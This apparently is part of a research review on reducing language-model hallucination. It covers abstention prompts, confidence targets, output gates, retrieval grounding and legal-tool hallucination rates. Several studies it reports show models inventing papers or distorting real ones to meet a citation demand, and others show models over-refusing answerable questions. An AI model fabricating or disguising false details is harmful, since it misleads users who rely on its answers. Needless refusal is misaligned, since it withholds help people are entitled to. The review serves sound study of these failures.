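| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 13.5 → 13.0 | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 |
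| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 25.9 → 10.2 | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 16.8 → 17.6 | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 13.3 → 8.8 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 |

The instruction clearly reduced fabrication in GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 but hardly changed it in the other two models. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the loss of correct answers a "safety tax", but only GPT-5 mini lost more than one point on average. It lost many more with the longest text, where its correct answers fell from 89% to 72% for stated facts and from 88% to 68% for inferences, while its fabrication fell from 27% to 10%. If a quiz has ten questions of each kind, as the scores suggest, GPT-5 mini gave 1.7 fewer fabrications and 3.7 fewer correct answers per quiz at that length with the instruction. Averaged over all lengths, it gave 1.6 fewer fabrications and 1.0 fewer correct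 answers.

A further test used a text of maximum length with ten facts scattered through it. When most of the facts were near the middle, GPT-5 mini answered 60% of the answerable questions correctly with the standard prompt and none with the anti-hallucination prompt. Its score for avoiding fabrication rose from 80% to 100%, but a model that replied "Not mentioned" to every question would also score 100%. These results come from one quiz per prompt. GPT-5 mini graded all the answers, including its own, although a human grader agreed with it on 59 of 60.

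More detailed instructions do not necessarily help. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (Jaaouine and King, 2025) reports a pilot study of 336 summaries, which six open models wrote from eight yeast biotechnology abstracts using seven prompts. The simplest prompt was the word "Summarise" followed by the abstract. Asking for "a concise abstract" made the summaries less similar in meaning to the source. A prompt that also specified five sections, such as methods and results, made no significant difference.

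Repeating one or two sentences of the abstract at the end of the prompt increased the overlap in wording. Randomly chosen sentences raised the average score more than sentences selected for their relevance to results, methods and conclusions. These scores don't measure fabrication directly. A model could score well by copying, since the longest abstract had 228 words and a summary could have about 225. Changing "increased" to "decreased" in a summary would lower its score very little.

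### Stating a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues proposed that benchmarks state a confidence target, t, with each question, and the matching penalty for a mistake, t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, although the paper gives it as 2. When the prompt states the penalty, developers don't have to guess how cautious their model should be, and a single model could in principle do best at every target.

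Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call such questions "open rubric" in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, using an equivalent scoring rule in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns the target t and a mistake earns 0. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the four models abstained more as the target rose, but that at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored lower than a model that always abstains. Therefore, fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at the 0.75 target were right, and fewer than 90% at the 0.9 target.

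In other tests, models barely responded to the stakes. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, answering is worthwhile only if a model is more than 99% confident. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and got more than 10% wrong. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) reports similar behaviour in two models that handle images as well as text. They attempted at least 98% of questions whether the prompt asked for 25% or 80% confidence.

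Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and asked the models how confident they were. The models' abstention rates hardly changed, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. Overconfidence partly explains this. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is more than 91% confident, and Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% on a set of very hard academic questions, just below that threshold. Overconfidence does not explain GPT-5 nano's results, because its stated confidence averaged 51% but its decisions matched the rule only 19% of the time.

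Moon's experiment shows that Mohamadi and colleagues are too general in concluding that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on 500 trivia questions, with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

| Prompt | No target | Target 0.5 | Target 0.75 | Target 0.9 |
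|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect, but raising the target had almost none. Without the line, a stricter target made the models abstain slightly less. If a benchmark reported only the rise from 20% to 91%, readers could easily conclude that the models were following the target. In eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 with the extra line included changed abstention by between −0.6 and +4.8 points.

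Moon then told the models the probability that their own answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the target. The 12 small versions still barely responded to the target. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond. But when they had to judge their own answers without this help, raising the target increased their abstentions by only about 3 points.

It is unclear why the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' test responded to the instructions when models in the other tests did not. Kalai and colleagues offered a reward for abstaining and asked for obscure facts. The tests by Mohamadi and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues stated penalties and used exam questions, many of which require reasoning. The models also differed, and the newest in any of these tests date from late 2025.

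Training can make a model follow a stated target, as He and colleagues showed with RLEC, but the learned behaviour may depend on the wording of the prompt. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to abstain according to the target. At a target of 0.75, the model answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt.

### Demands that the model cannot easily meet

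A prompt's requirements can conflict with what the model has learned. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. This was hard to do because many of the best-known papers in these fields appeared at conferences. The prompt required a journal, volume, issue and page numbers for every paper and allowed no explanations, which ruled out answering "I don't know". Twenty students searched Google Scholar for the listed papers, and Niimi checked their work.

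Each model answered with reasoning on and with reasoning off (for Gemini, set to the minimum). Each column covers 250 recommendations. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other three rows.

| Recommendation | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, openly not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
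| Real paper, falsely placed in a journal | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Real journal article | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

The second row shows how a model can satisfy a demand by distorting a fact. With reasoning on, one model gave the correct title, authors and year for Autoformer, a well-known NeurIPS paper on forecasting. But it placed the paper in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* and made up a volume, issue and page range. The resulting record looks like one for a journal article, and most of it is true. This resembles the problem with using logical rules in training, where a model can become consistent by giving up a true belief.

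When a model invented a whole paper, it was often a survey or review, a form that would be plausible for any topic. With reasoning on, 25 of the 57 invented papers were surveys or reviews. One was a review of "privacy-preserving knowledge distillation" in *IEEE Access*, a journal that covers many subjects.

Reasoning mostly helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini find papers that met the demand, but it also made them more likely to falsify the rest. GPT-5.2's violations fell by 61.6 points with reasoning. Real journal articles made up 52.8 of those points, distortions 6.0 and inventions 2.8, and the increase in inventions is small enough to be chance. Gemini's violations fell by 40 points, with 28 going to real journal articles and 6 each to distortions and inventions. These figures support a milder conclusion than Niimi's claim that reasoning models replace honest violations of the demand with distortions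 that are harder to detect.

Some records of real papers also had wrong details. Reasoning raised the share of completely accurate records from 56% to 66% for GPT-5.2 but lowered it from 63% to 49% for Gemini.

Users who add a restriction should therefore tell the model what to do when nothing meets it, such as return fewer papers or label a conference paper as one. Niimi recommends this kind of instruction but did not test it. The experiment also did not include a prompt without the journal requirement, so we cannot tell how many of the false records the requirement caused. Users also need to check the detail they restricted. Searching for the title exposes an invented paper, but the search will still find a real paper if the model got only its place of publication wrong.

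### Blocking the answer from outside

A model instructed to abstain decides for itself when to do so, whereas an external gate is a separate program that blocks answers with weak support. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, a gate, both together, and neither.

The gate used three signals, each between 0 and 1:

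- Agreement is the share of three sampled answers that give the most common answer.
- Stability is the overlap in wording when the program rephrases the question.
- Source overlap is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text.

support deficit = 1 − (agreement + stability + source overlap) / 3

The gate blocked any answer with a deficit above 0.55. Hintsanen wrote 50 questions, ten each of five types: answerable from the supplied text, unanswerable, based on two conflicting sources, accompanied by related but unhelpful text, and unanswerable with pressure to sound confident. The table shows how often three older OpenAI models gave an answer that Hintsanen counted as a hallucination.

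| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

The instruction worked much better than the gate. With it, however, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each declined one of the ten answerable questions, and adding the gate could not restore the withheld answers. The gate alone let through every answerable question, but when sources conflicted, it also let through seven of ten unsupported answers from each of these two models. The models had picked one source and repeated its answer consistently. Even an answer with the lowest values reported for such cases (agreement 0.67, stability 0.46 and source overlap 0.26) has a deficit of 0.54 and just passes the gate.

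Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination requires both mechanisms. The only evidence for this in the test is that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave three hallucinated answers with the instruction alone and two with both mechanisms. The other two models gave none in either condition. Hintsanen ran no significance tests.

A second test supports the gate more strongly. It used 100 questions from TruthfulQA without any source text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a correct one from memory. It therefore measures whether the system abstains as required, not whether its answers are true. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained every time when instructed to, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on only 62 questions. The gate blocked 98 to 100 answers from each model. Using both mechanisms takes about 22 model calls per question, which is a lot for ordinary conversation.

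A gate can also enforce a confidence target when the model doesn't follow it. Moon asked the small models whether each of their answers was true, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability that the answer was right, and withheld the answer if that probability was below the target. At a target of 0.5, 46% of the answers got through and 71% of those were right. At 0.75, 17% got through and 82% of those were right, and at 0.9, 4% got through and 89% of those were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered 7% to 9% of questions at every target.

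This gate needs to be calibrated on suitable questions. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and used it on the more obscure facts in PopQA, it let through 29% of answers at a target of 0.75 and scored lower than always abstaining would have. Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to the confidence that models stated in words. This improved all ten models' scores on the hard academic questions, but every score stayed below zero, the score for always abstaining.

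### Knowing when to abstain

An instruction adds no facts beyond those the user writes into it, so telling a model to be accurate cannot produce a birthday the model never learned. The instruction can only make the model more likely to abstain than to guess, and whether that helps depends on whether the withheld answers would have been right or wrong.

Suppose a model that must answer every question gets 60 of 100 right. If an instruction makes it abstain on a random half of the questions, it gives 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 40% of its answers are still wrong. If it abstains on 30 questions it would get wrong and 6 it would get right, it gives 54 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so about 16% are wrong. The second result requires an internal signal that separates the questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong.

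Models do have such a signal, and it influences what they do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four answer options each. They first measured the models' confidence when abstaining was not an option. When they allowed abstention, the models abstained mainly on the questions where their confidence had been low. In Gemma 3 27B, they also altered the internal activity that distinguishes high confidence from low. The model abstained less when they boosted confidence and more when they suppressed it.

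The models also responded to a confidence threshold in the prompt, but not precisely. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when told to abstain if its confidence was below 10%. Each question had four options, so the best guess had at least a 25% chance of being right, and a model that followed the rule with sensible estimates would never have abstained.

Moon's small models withheld most of their correct answers when given a blunt instruction about abstaining. When they had to answer, they got about 47% of the questions right. With the "I abstain" line and a target of 0.5, they answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. They chose well which questions to answer, but gave only about 6 correct answers per 100 questions, about 41 fewer than when they had to answer.

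This kind of over-refusal comes from an overly strict cut-off, which better wording or an external threshold can correct. Confident errors are harder to prevent. If a model gives the same false date every time with high confidence, an instruction to abstain when confidence is low does not apply.

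## How far does confining a model to supplied documents help?

Retrieval-augmented generation, unlike an instruction to abstain, can supply a fact that the model never learned. Developers often also instruct the model to answer only from the retrieved documents, so that it doesn't fill gaps with guesses. The result depends on which documents the search finds and how the model uses them.

### Where errors enter

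Suppose an applicant asks a university's assistant which English test score the master's degree in law requires. The correct answer is 7.0.

1. A search program splits the university's web pages into short passages and scores each one against the question, by shared words, similar meaning or both. If the page on the law degree is missing or scores too low, the search finds nothing relevant.
2. The system keeps the highest-scoring passages, often five. It may select a wrong source, such as last year's page, which gives 6.5.
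3. The system puts the passages into the prompt with the question and its instructions. The model may ignore the right passage and give 6.5 because most degrees require that score.
4. The model writes the answer. It may correctly give 7.0 but add from memory that the university accepts a certain online test, which no passage mentions.

When the search fails, a model confined to the documents can't use what it learned in training instead. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that had to answer only from its context. When it received three true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. Even with normal retrieval, it was about six points less accurate than with no documents. Without documents, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team, but with them it replied "Not enough information". The questions were about well-known subjects, so the model's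 memory was unusually useful.

A model can also fail to use an answer that is in the supplied text. In an experiment in *Signed but Steerable* (2026), keeping only the three best sentences from the retrieved text cut correct answers from 75% to 44%, although the answer still appeared in 96% of the shortened texts. The model mostly abstained instead of giving wrong answers.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, measured how often models add claims from memory. Each of 30 cases had a three-part question and reference material that covered some or all of the parts. When the prompt only introduced the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims for 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. A short instruction to answer only from the material and point out any gaps reduced these rates to 0% and 6%.

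Most of the remaining errors exaggerated the source. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". When the models were given the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's added or strengthened a claim. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge, put the rates for the same answers at 17% and 19%. The two judges agreed with Mohammadi's own labels on only 20 and 22 of 30 parts, so the true rates are uncertain.

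### Sufficient context

A passage can be about the right subject without containing the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the supplied text sufficient if it allows a plausible, definite answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to identify Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

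Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can check whether a text is sufficient before it replies. But it also means a false text can count as sufficient, as last year's page with the 6.5 requirement would.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate whether the supplied text was sufficient to answer each question, and its ratings matched human labels on 93% of 115 test questions. The table shows how four models from 2024 answered the same questions, 63 with sufficient text and 52 without. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

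| Model | Sufficient text (right / abstained / wrong) | Insufficient text (right / abstained / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

The study's best-known claim is that adding documents can make a model more likely to answer incorrectly. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary of the work, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. It suggests that any related text increases the model's confidence.

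The comparison exaggerates the effect if the two figures cover different questions. In the paper's breakdown, the results without documents cover a whole question set, while the results for insufficient text cover only the questions on which retrieval fell short, which may be harder. The paper also reports that on FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstentions fell from 100% without documents to 18.6% with retrieval. That fall may be mostly desirable, because the supplied pages were sufficient to answer 77.4% of the questions.

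### The same unanswerable questions, with and without documents

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by asking each model the same unanswerable questions with and without documents. The documents came from the wiki for the video game Minecraft as it stood in March 2025. The 300 unanswerable questions were about features that appeared on the wiki later, and another 700 questions had answers in the old pages. Models given documents could also use their own knowledge.

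One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The old wiki lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the passages didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that the item didn't exist and would provide 0 points. The study doesn't count such denials as abstentions, because the old wiki can't show what the game has added since.

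The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which models abstained and their accuracy on answerable ones. In the last column of each group, models could request up to two more rounds of search.

| Model | Abstained: no documents | Abstained: five passages | Abstained: more searches | Accuracy: no documents | Accuracy: five passages | Accuracy: more searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
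| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 54.1 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0 | 70.3 | 52.7 | 37.7 | 73.9 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 6.0 | 83.3 | 76.0 | 33.4 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.7 | 73.7 | 66.0 | 26.5 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning | 0.5 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 26.3 | 76.3 | 79.2 |
| Average of 40 model settings | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 | 24.3 | 68.5 | 69.3 |

Supplying five passages therefore made models much better at recognising missing information, the opposite of what Joren and colleagues reported. The models' starting points may explain much of the difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro already abstained so often without documents that it had little room to abstain more, while most models in the Minecraft test began by guessing or denying. A list of four kinds of armour may also make it easier to notice that copper is missing.

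More text, however, made the models less likely to abstain. Giving 11 models ten passages instead of five lowered their average abstention rate from 56.8% to 51.7%. Further searches also lowered the rate for most models. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching again it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, also found that longer contexts bring in irrelevant text that makes answers worse.

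Further searches added little accuracy in the Minecraft test, probably because the first search had already found the necessary passage for 91% of the answerable questions. They are more useful when a question requires several facts. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which a separate checker identifies missing information and requests another search. In Google's own test, the system correctly answered 90.1% of 824 questions that required several facts. All of these questions had known answers, so the test didn't measure whether the system stops when no document contains the answer.

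The search method also affects how often a model refuses to answer when the evidence is missing. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) reports a test in which the passages needed for the answer had been removed. A system that searched for exact terms refused 82.8% of the questions, compared with 76.7% for one that also searched by similarity of meaning. Its rate of wrong answers was also lower, at 8.3% against 12.8%. A search for exact terms can return nothing, which is a clearer sign of missing evidence than a page about something similar.

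Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's abstention rate and its size or release date, though they didn't test the largest models of late 2026. Training a model to abstain raised the rate but also led it to decline many answerable questions. After training, one 3-billion-parameter model abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, and attempted only 43.6% of answerable ones.

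Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, which measures whether answers stay within a supplied document, also suggests that newer models don't always follow documents better. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports December 2025 scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 54.7% for Grok 4 and 36.2% for OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions answered from memory and 20 points higher on questions answered with search, but 5 points lower on grounding. Newer models have since replaced all five, so these scores don't show how well today's best models do.

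### When the source is wrong

A model that follows its documents closely will also repeat their mistakes. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested this with three small open models. Some prompts had passages that didn't contain the answer, while others had one passage with a false answer. For example, a passage that had identified a singer as Tami Lynn was changed to name Anne Archer instead.

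The models were told to abstain if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when a passage was false. Of the answers they gave when a passage was false, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% gave the correct one. The false passage contained an answer, so the instruction to abstain did not apply.

Setiawan also had the models answer without documents and made the system abstain when that answer conflicted with the one based on documents. This cut the answer rate on misleading questions to 13.3% but discarded many correct answers. Documents are most useful when they correct or add to what a model learned in training, and in those cases the two answers differ.

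Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, go further in the other direction and train models to reuse the source's own words. They had noticed that, among six models, those that copied more also hallucinated less. They measure copying in two ways:

copy coverage = total length of copied fragments / length of answer

copy density = sum of squared fragment lengths / length of answer

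In a 40-token answer, one copied run of 20 tokens gives a coverage of 0.5 and a density of 10. Twenty separate copied tokens give the same coverage but a density of only 0.5.

Three prompts produce answers with a lot of copying. CP-Order selects relevant sentences and puts them in order, CP-Link adds short transitions, and CP-Refine has a writer revise its answer after comments from a reviewer until it copies enough. The training then works as follows:

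1. The system writes six answers to each question, three with these prompts and three with ordinary ones.
2. Automatic checks filter the answers for faithfulness, copying, relevance and fluency, and a judge model ranks the rest.
3. The system adds the correct final answer to the best copied response and wrong final answers to the other copied ones.
4. Direct preference optimisation trains the model to prefer the best response over the others.

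Llama 3 8B scored 92.8% on a test called FaithEval after training on 365 examples. The best competing method, trained on 18,000 examples, scored 80.2%. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 89.3% and 77.1%. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, at 92.6% against 68.1%, but the competing methods there used no extra training, just a prompt or a change to how the model selects words.

As in the ConFiQA test of BALTO, these passages contain deliberate falsehoods, and an answer counts as correct if it follows them. The score of 92.8% is therefore the share of the model's answers that followed a false passage.

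Copying also works poorly for questions that require combining information. If one report gives a company's sales for January to June and another gives them for July to December, neither contains the annual total, so a model can't copy it. Strict copying can hurt readability too. With Mistral 7B, CP-Order's average perplexity was 47.3, versus 26.8 for an ordinary prompt telling the model to rely on the source. CP-Refine, which allows rewording, had a perplexity of 21.0 and was nearly as faithful as CP-Order.

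### Repeating the prompt and judging the answers

For some narrow tasks, mathematics can give a guarantee. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, consider tasks with a fixed input and an exact test of correctness, such as finding a particular word in a text. If each separate run has probability p of being right, the chance that N runs are all wrong is

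(1 − p)^N

With p = 0.6, five runs are all wrong about 1% of the time. The system still has to find the right answer among the five, so a judge model accepts or rejects each one. If it accepts right answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability b, the chance that it accepts none is

(1 − pa − (1 − p)b)^N

This formula counts an accepted wrong answer as a success, so a more careless judge makes this number look better. What matters to the user is how often the selected answer is wrong. If the system picks at random among the accepted answers, that rate is

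(1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b)

For p = 0.6, a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, the rate is 18%. The number of runs, N, doesn't appear in the formula, so more runs don't lower the rate.

More judging can lower the share of selected answers that are wrong. Rautenberg and Schippkus judge each accepted answer K more times and keep it only if a majority of those judgments approve it. With 17 judgments, a majority approves a wrong answer about 1.2% of the time, and the share of wrong answers among those selected falls to about 0.3%.

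The guarantee assumes that the judgments are independent, even those about the same answer. Suppose a judge accepts a quarter of wrong answers. If its mistakes are random each time, a majority vote removes most of them. If it always accepts the same quarter because those answers look convincing, all 17 judgments repeat the mistake and the rate stays at 18%. The model must also have some chance of being right. If it misreads the text the same way every time, p is zero and repetition doesn't help.

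The experimental results matched the formulas, but the experiments didn't test the assumption about judges. Qwen3 4B performed three word-finding tasks, and a program simulated the judge by randomly reversing the correct verdict 25% of the time, so its mistakes were independent by design.

### Filtering the questions

A filter can reject a question before the model answers it. A scope filter accepts only questions on a declared subject, such as a university's courses. An answerability filter checks whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question. Both usually compute a score and reject questions that score below a threshold.

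Questions on a different subject are much easier to recognise than related questions that the documents don't answer. In the *Signed but Steerable* experiment with full passages, the model itself refused 99% of questions from outside the collection, but only 66% of unanswerable questions on subjects the collection covered. A scope filter would therefore add little in that experiment, and it would accept the question about the law degree even if the right page were missing.

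Answerability scores don't transfer well between collections. The same study measured how often each score ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one, where chance is 50%. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, two relevance measures reached 63% and 69%, while a reading model that compares its best answer with the option "no answer" reached 86%. On MS MARCO, a set of search queries, the relevance measures reached 76% and 83% and the reading model 70%. The best method on each set had been trained on that set, so developers need to calibrate a filter on their own users' questions.

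Even an accurate filter can reject questions that the model would get right. On Joren and colleagues' larger question sets, models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions whose supplied text was insufficient, by using their own knowledge or guessing. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency rating with the model's confidence and had the model abstain when the combined score was low. For the same share of questions answered, this raised accuracy on those answers by up to about 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone. It didn't help Gemma on MuSiQue, where the model answered only 18.4% of questions correctly.

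Models that decide for themselves whether a question can be answered also decline some that can. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of questions for which it had enough information, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares three commercial systems that were right on 97–98% of the questions they answered. CustomGPT.ai declined 11.1% of questions and Gemini declined 0.2%. At these rates, CustomGPT.ai would give about 100 fewer right answers than Gemini per 1,000 questions, and only about 8 fewer wrong ones.

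Whether a filter is worthwhile depends heavily on the share of questions that are unanswerable. Suppose a model answers every answerable question correctly and invents an answer to 30% of unanswerable ones. A filter is then added that wrongly rejects 10% of answerable questions and accepts 20% of unanswerable ones. If 200 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, the filter prevents 48 false answers and blocks 80 correct ones, which may be worthwhile when errors are dangerous. If only 20 are unanswerable, it prevents about 5 false answers and blocks 98 correct ones.

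## Where do these methods fall short in law and medicine?

Suppose a legal brief contains 20 citations, each with an independent 2% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. To cut that chance to 1%, the error rate per citation would have to fall to about 0.05%.

The 2% average doesn't determine how many briefs contain an error. A hundred such briefs have 2,000 citations, of which about 40 are false. Those 40 could be spread across 40 briefs, or they could all be in two briefs that cite only invented cases.

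Averages are also a poor measure of rare but severe errors. An error that occurs once in 1,000 answers has a 74% chance of never appearing in a test of 300 questions, but a service that gives a million answers would make it about 1,000 times. An unweighted error rate counts a misspelled name the same as a tenfold overdose.

### Legal research tools that use retrieval

Companies that sell legal research tools have promised that retrieval would prevent hallucination. In 2023, for example, LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such promises with more than 200 legal questions. They preregistered the study, fixing its design before they saw any results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

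Three legal tools each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time: Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. GPT-4, a general-purpose chatbot, hallucinated more often, so the legal tools reduced the problem but were far from eliminating it.

A vendor's promise that its tool cites real cases can be true even when the tool's answer is wrong, for example when it links to a real decision but gets the court's ruling backwards. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) summarises a review of vendors' marketing by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, who concluded that most vendors had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

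The tools have changed since Magesh and colleagues tested them, so the hallucination rates from that study may no longer apply. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites those rates as evidence that legal tools with retrieval hallucinate, and gives *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals decision, as an example.

A newer benchmark tests agents (models that carry out a task in many steps) on the kind of work a law firm would give a junior lawyer. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, designed the tasks. Each comes with a closed set of documents, such as contracts, emails and firm templates, and the agent has to produce a document that a lawyer could review. In one task, the agent has to report which of a company's contracts restrict a change of ownership.

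Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* covers 120 private tasks, five in each of 24 areas of law. Three AI judges mark every document against a list of criteria. A separate check compares the document with the task's sources and classes each hallucination as minor or material. A material hallucination would mislead a reader on a point of substance, and a single one reduces the task's score to zero. Otherwise, the score is the average share of judges that find that a document meets every criterion. The table shows some results from early December 2026, with each model at its maximum reasoning setting.

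| Model | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 91.2% | 0.36 | 9.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of the criteria but also made by far the most material hallucinations, so ranking the models by criteria alone would put the least trustworthy one first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads AA-Omniscience, which tests recall of facts from memory, but here it made three material hallucinations for every four tasks, so knowing many facts and keeping to a set of documents are evidently different skills.

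Hallucination is no longer the main obstacle for the best model. Astra for Law averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or three or four across all 120 tasks, so hallucinations can explain a loss of at most about 3 points. It lost the other 76 points or so because its documents missed at least one criterion. Small chances of failure add up across criteria, as they do across claims. If a task had 27 independent criteria and a model met each with a probability of 94.4%, it would meet all of them only 21% of the time.

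The check compares the work with the documents supplied for the task, so it measures something narrower than the research test by Magesh and colleagues, which required the tools to find the relevant law themselves.

### Invented cases in court

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. With a few exceptions, it includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. An accusation by the other side isn't enough.

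The database listed 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). In Britain, a separate tracker that also includes suspected cases reached 100 in October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

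The total keeps growing, but the number of new cases per quarter seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and doesn't consider the number of cases large.

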